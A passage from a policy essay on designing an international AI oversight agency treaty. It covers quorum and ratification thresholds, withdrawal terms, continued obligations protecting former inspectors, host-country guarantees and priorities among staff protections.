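An agency's first members would have even more power. Magliveras points out that WAICO could begin work with three members, two of whom would make a quorum. He thinks one vote could then carry a decision, but decisions need a two-thirds majority, so this would be true only if the other member abstained. Two governments could still write rules for an organisation that dozens of others might join later. Miotti's treaty could also start with two governments. An AI agency should require more ratifications than this, including some from states without a leading AI company, before its members adopt any staff regulations.

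The treaty also has to deal with states that leave. Miotti's draft would let a state withdraw with six months' notice, and WAICO requires at least a year. If a state's promises about former inspectors ended when it left, its intelligence service could question its nationals who had worked for the agency about every data centre they had visited once they returned home. WAICO's agreement keeps existing obligations in force after withdrawal, and Magliveras gives unpaid contributions as an example. An AI treaty should expressly do the same for the promises about former inspectors.

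The host country would need to make further promises, usually in a separate headquarters agreement, because it controls the visas of foreign staff and their families and could retaliate against an inspector whose report it disliked. A host without a leading AI company would have less motive to do this.

Each added promise gives a government another reason not to join. A state with a large intelligence service may refuse to limit whom it can question, and one with powerful AI companies may refuse to change its employment law for a few dozen inspectors. If negotiators had to choose, the ban on pressure and the immunity for official acts should come first, because staff need both from their first day. Members could add limits on the jobs staff can take after leaving in a protocol before the first inspectors leave. By then, though, the agency would already be inspecting, and governments might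 have less reason to agree to more.
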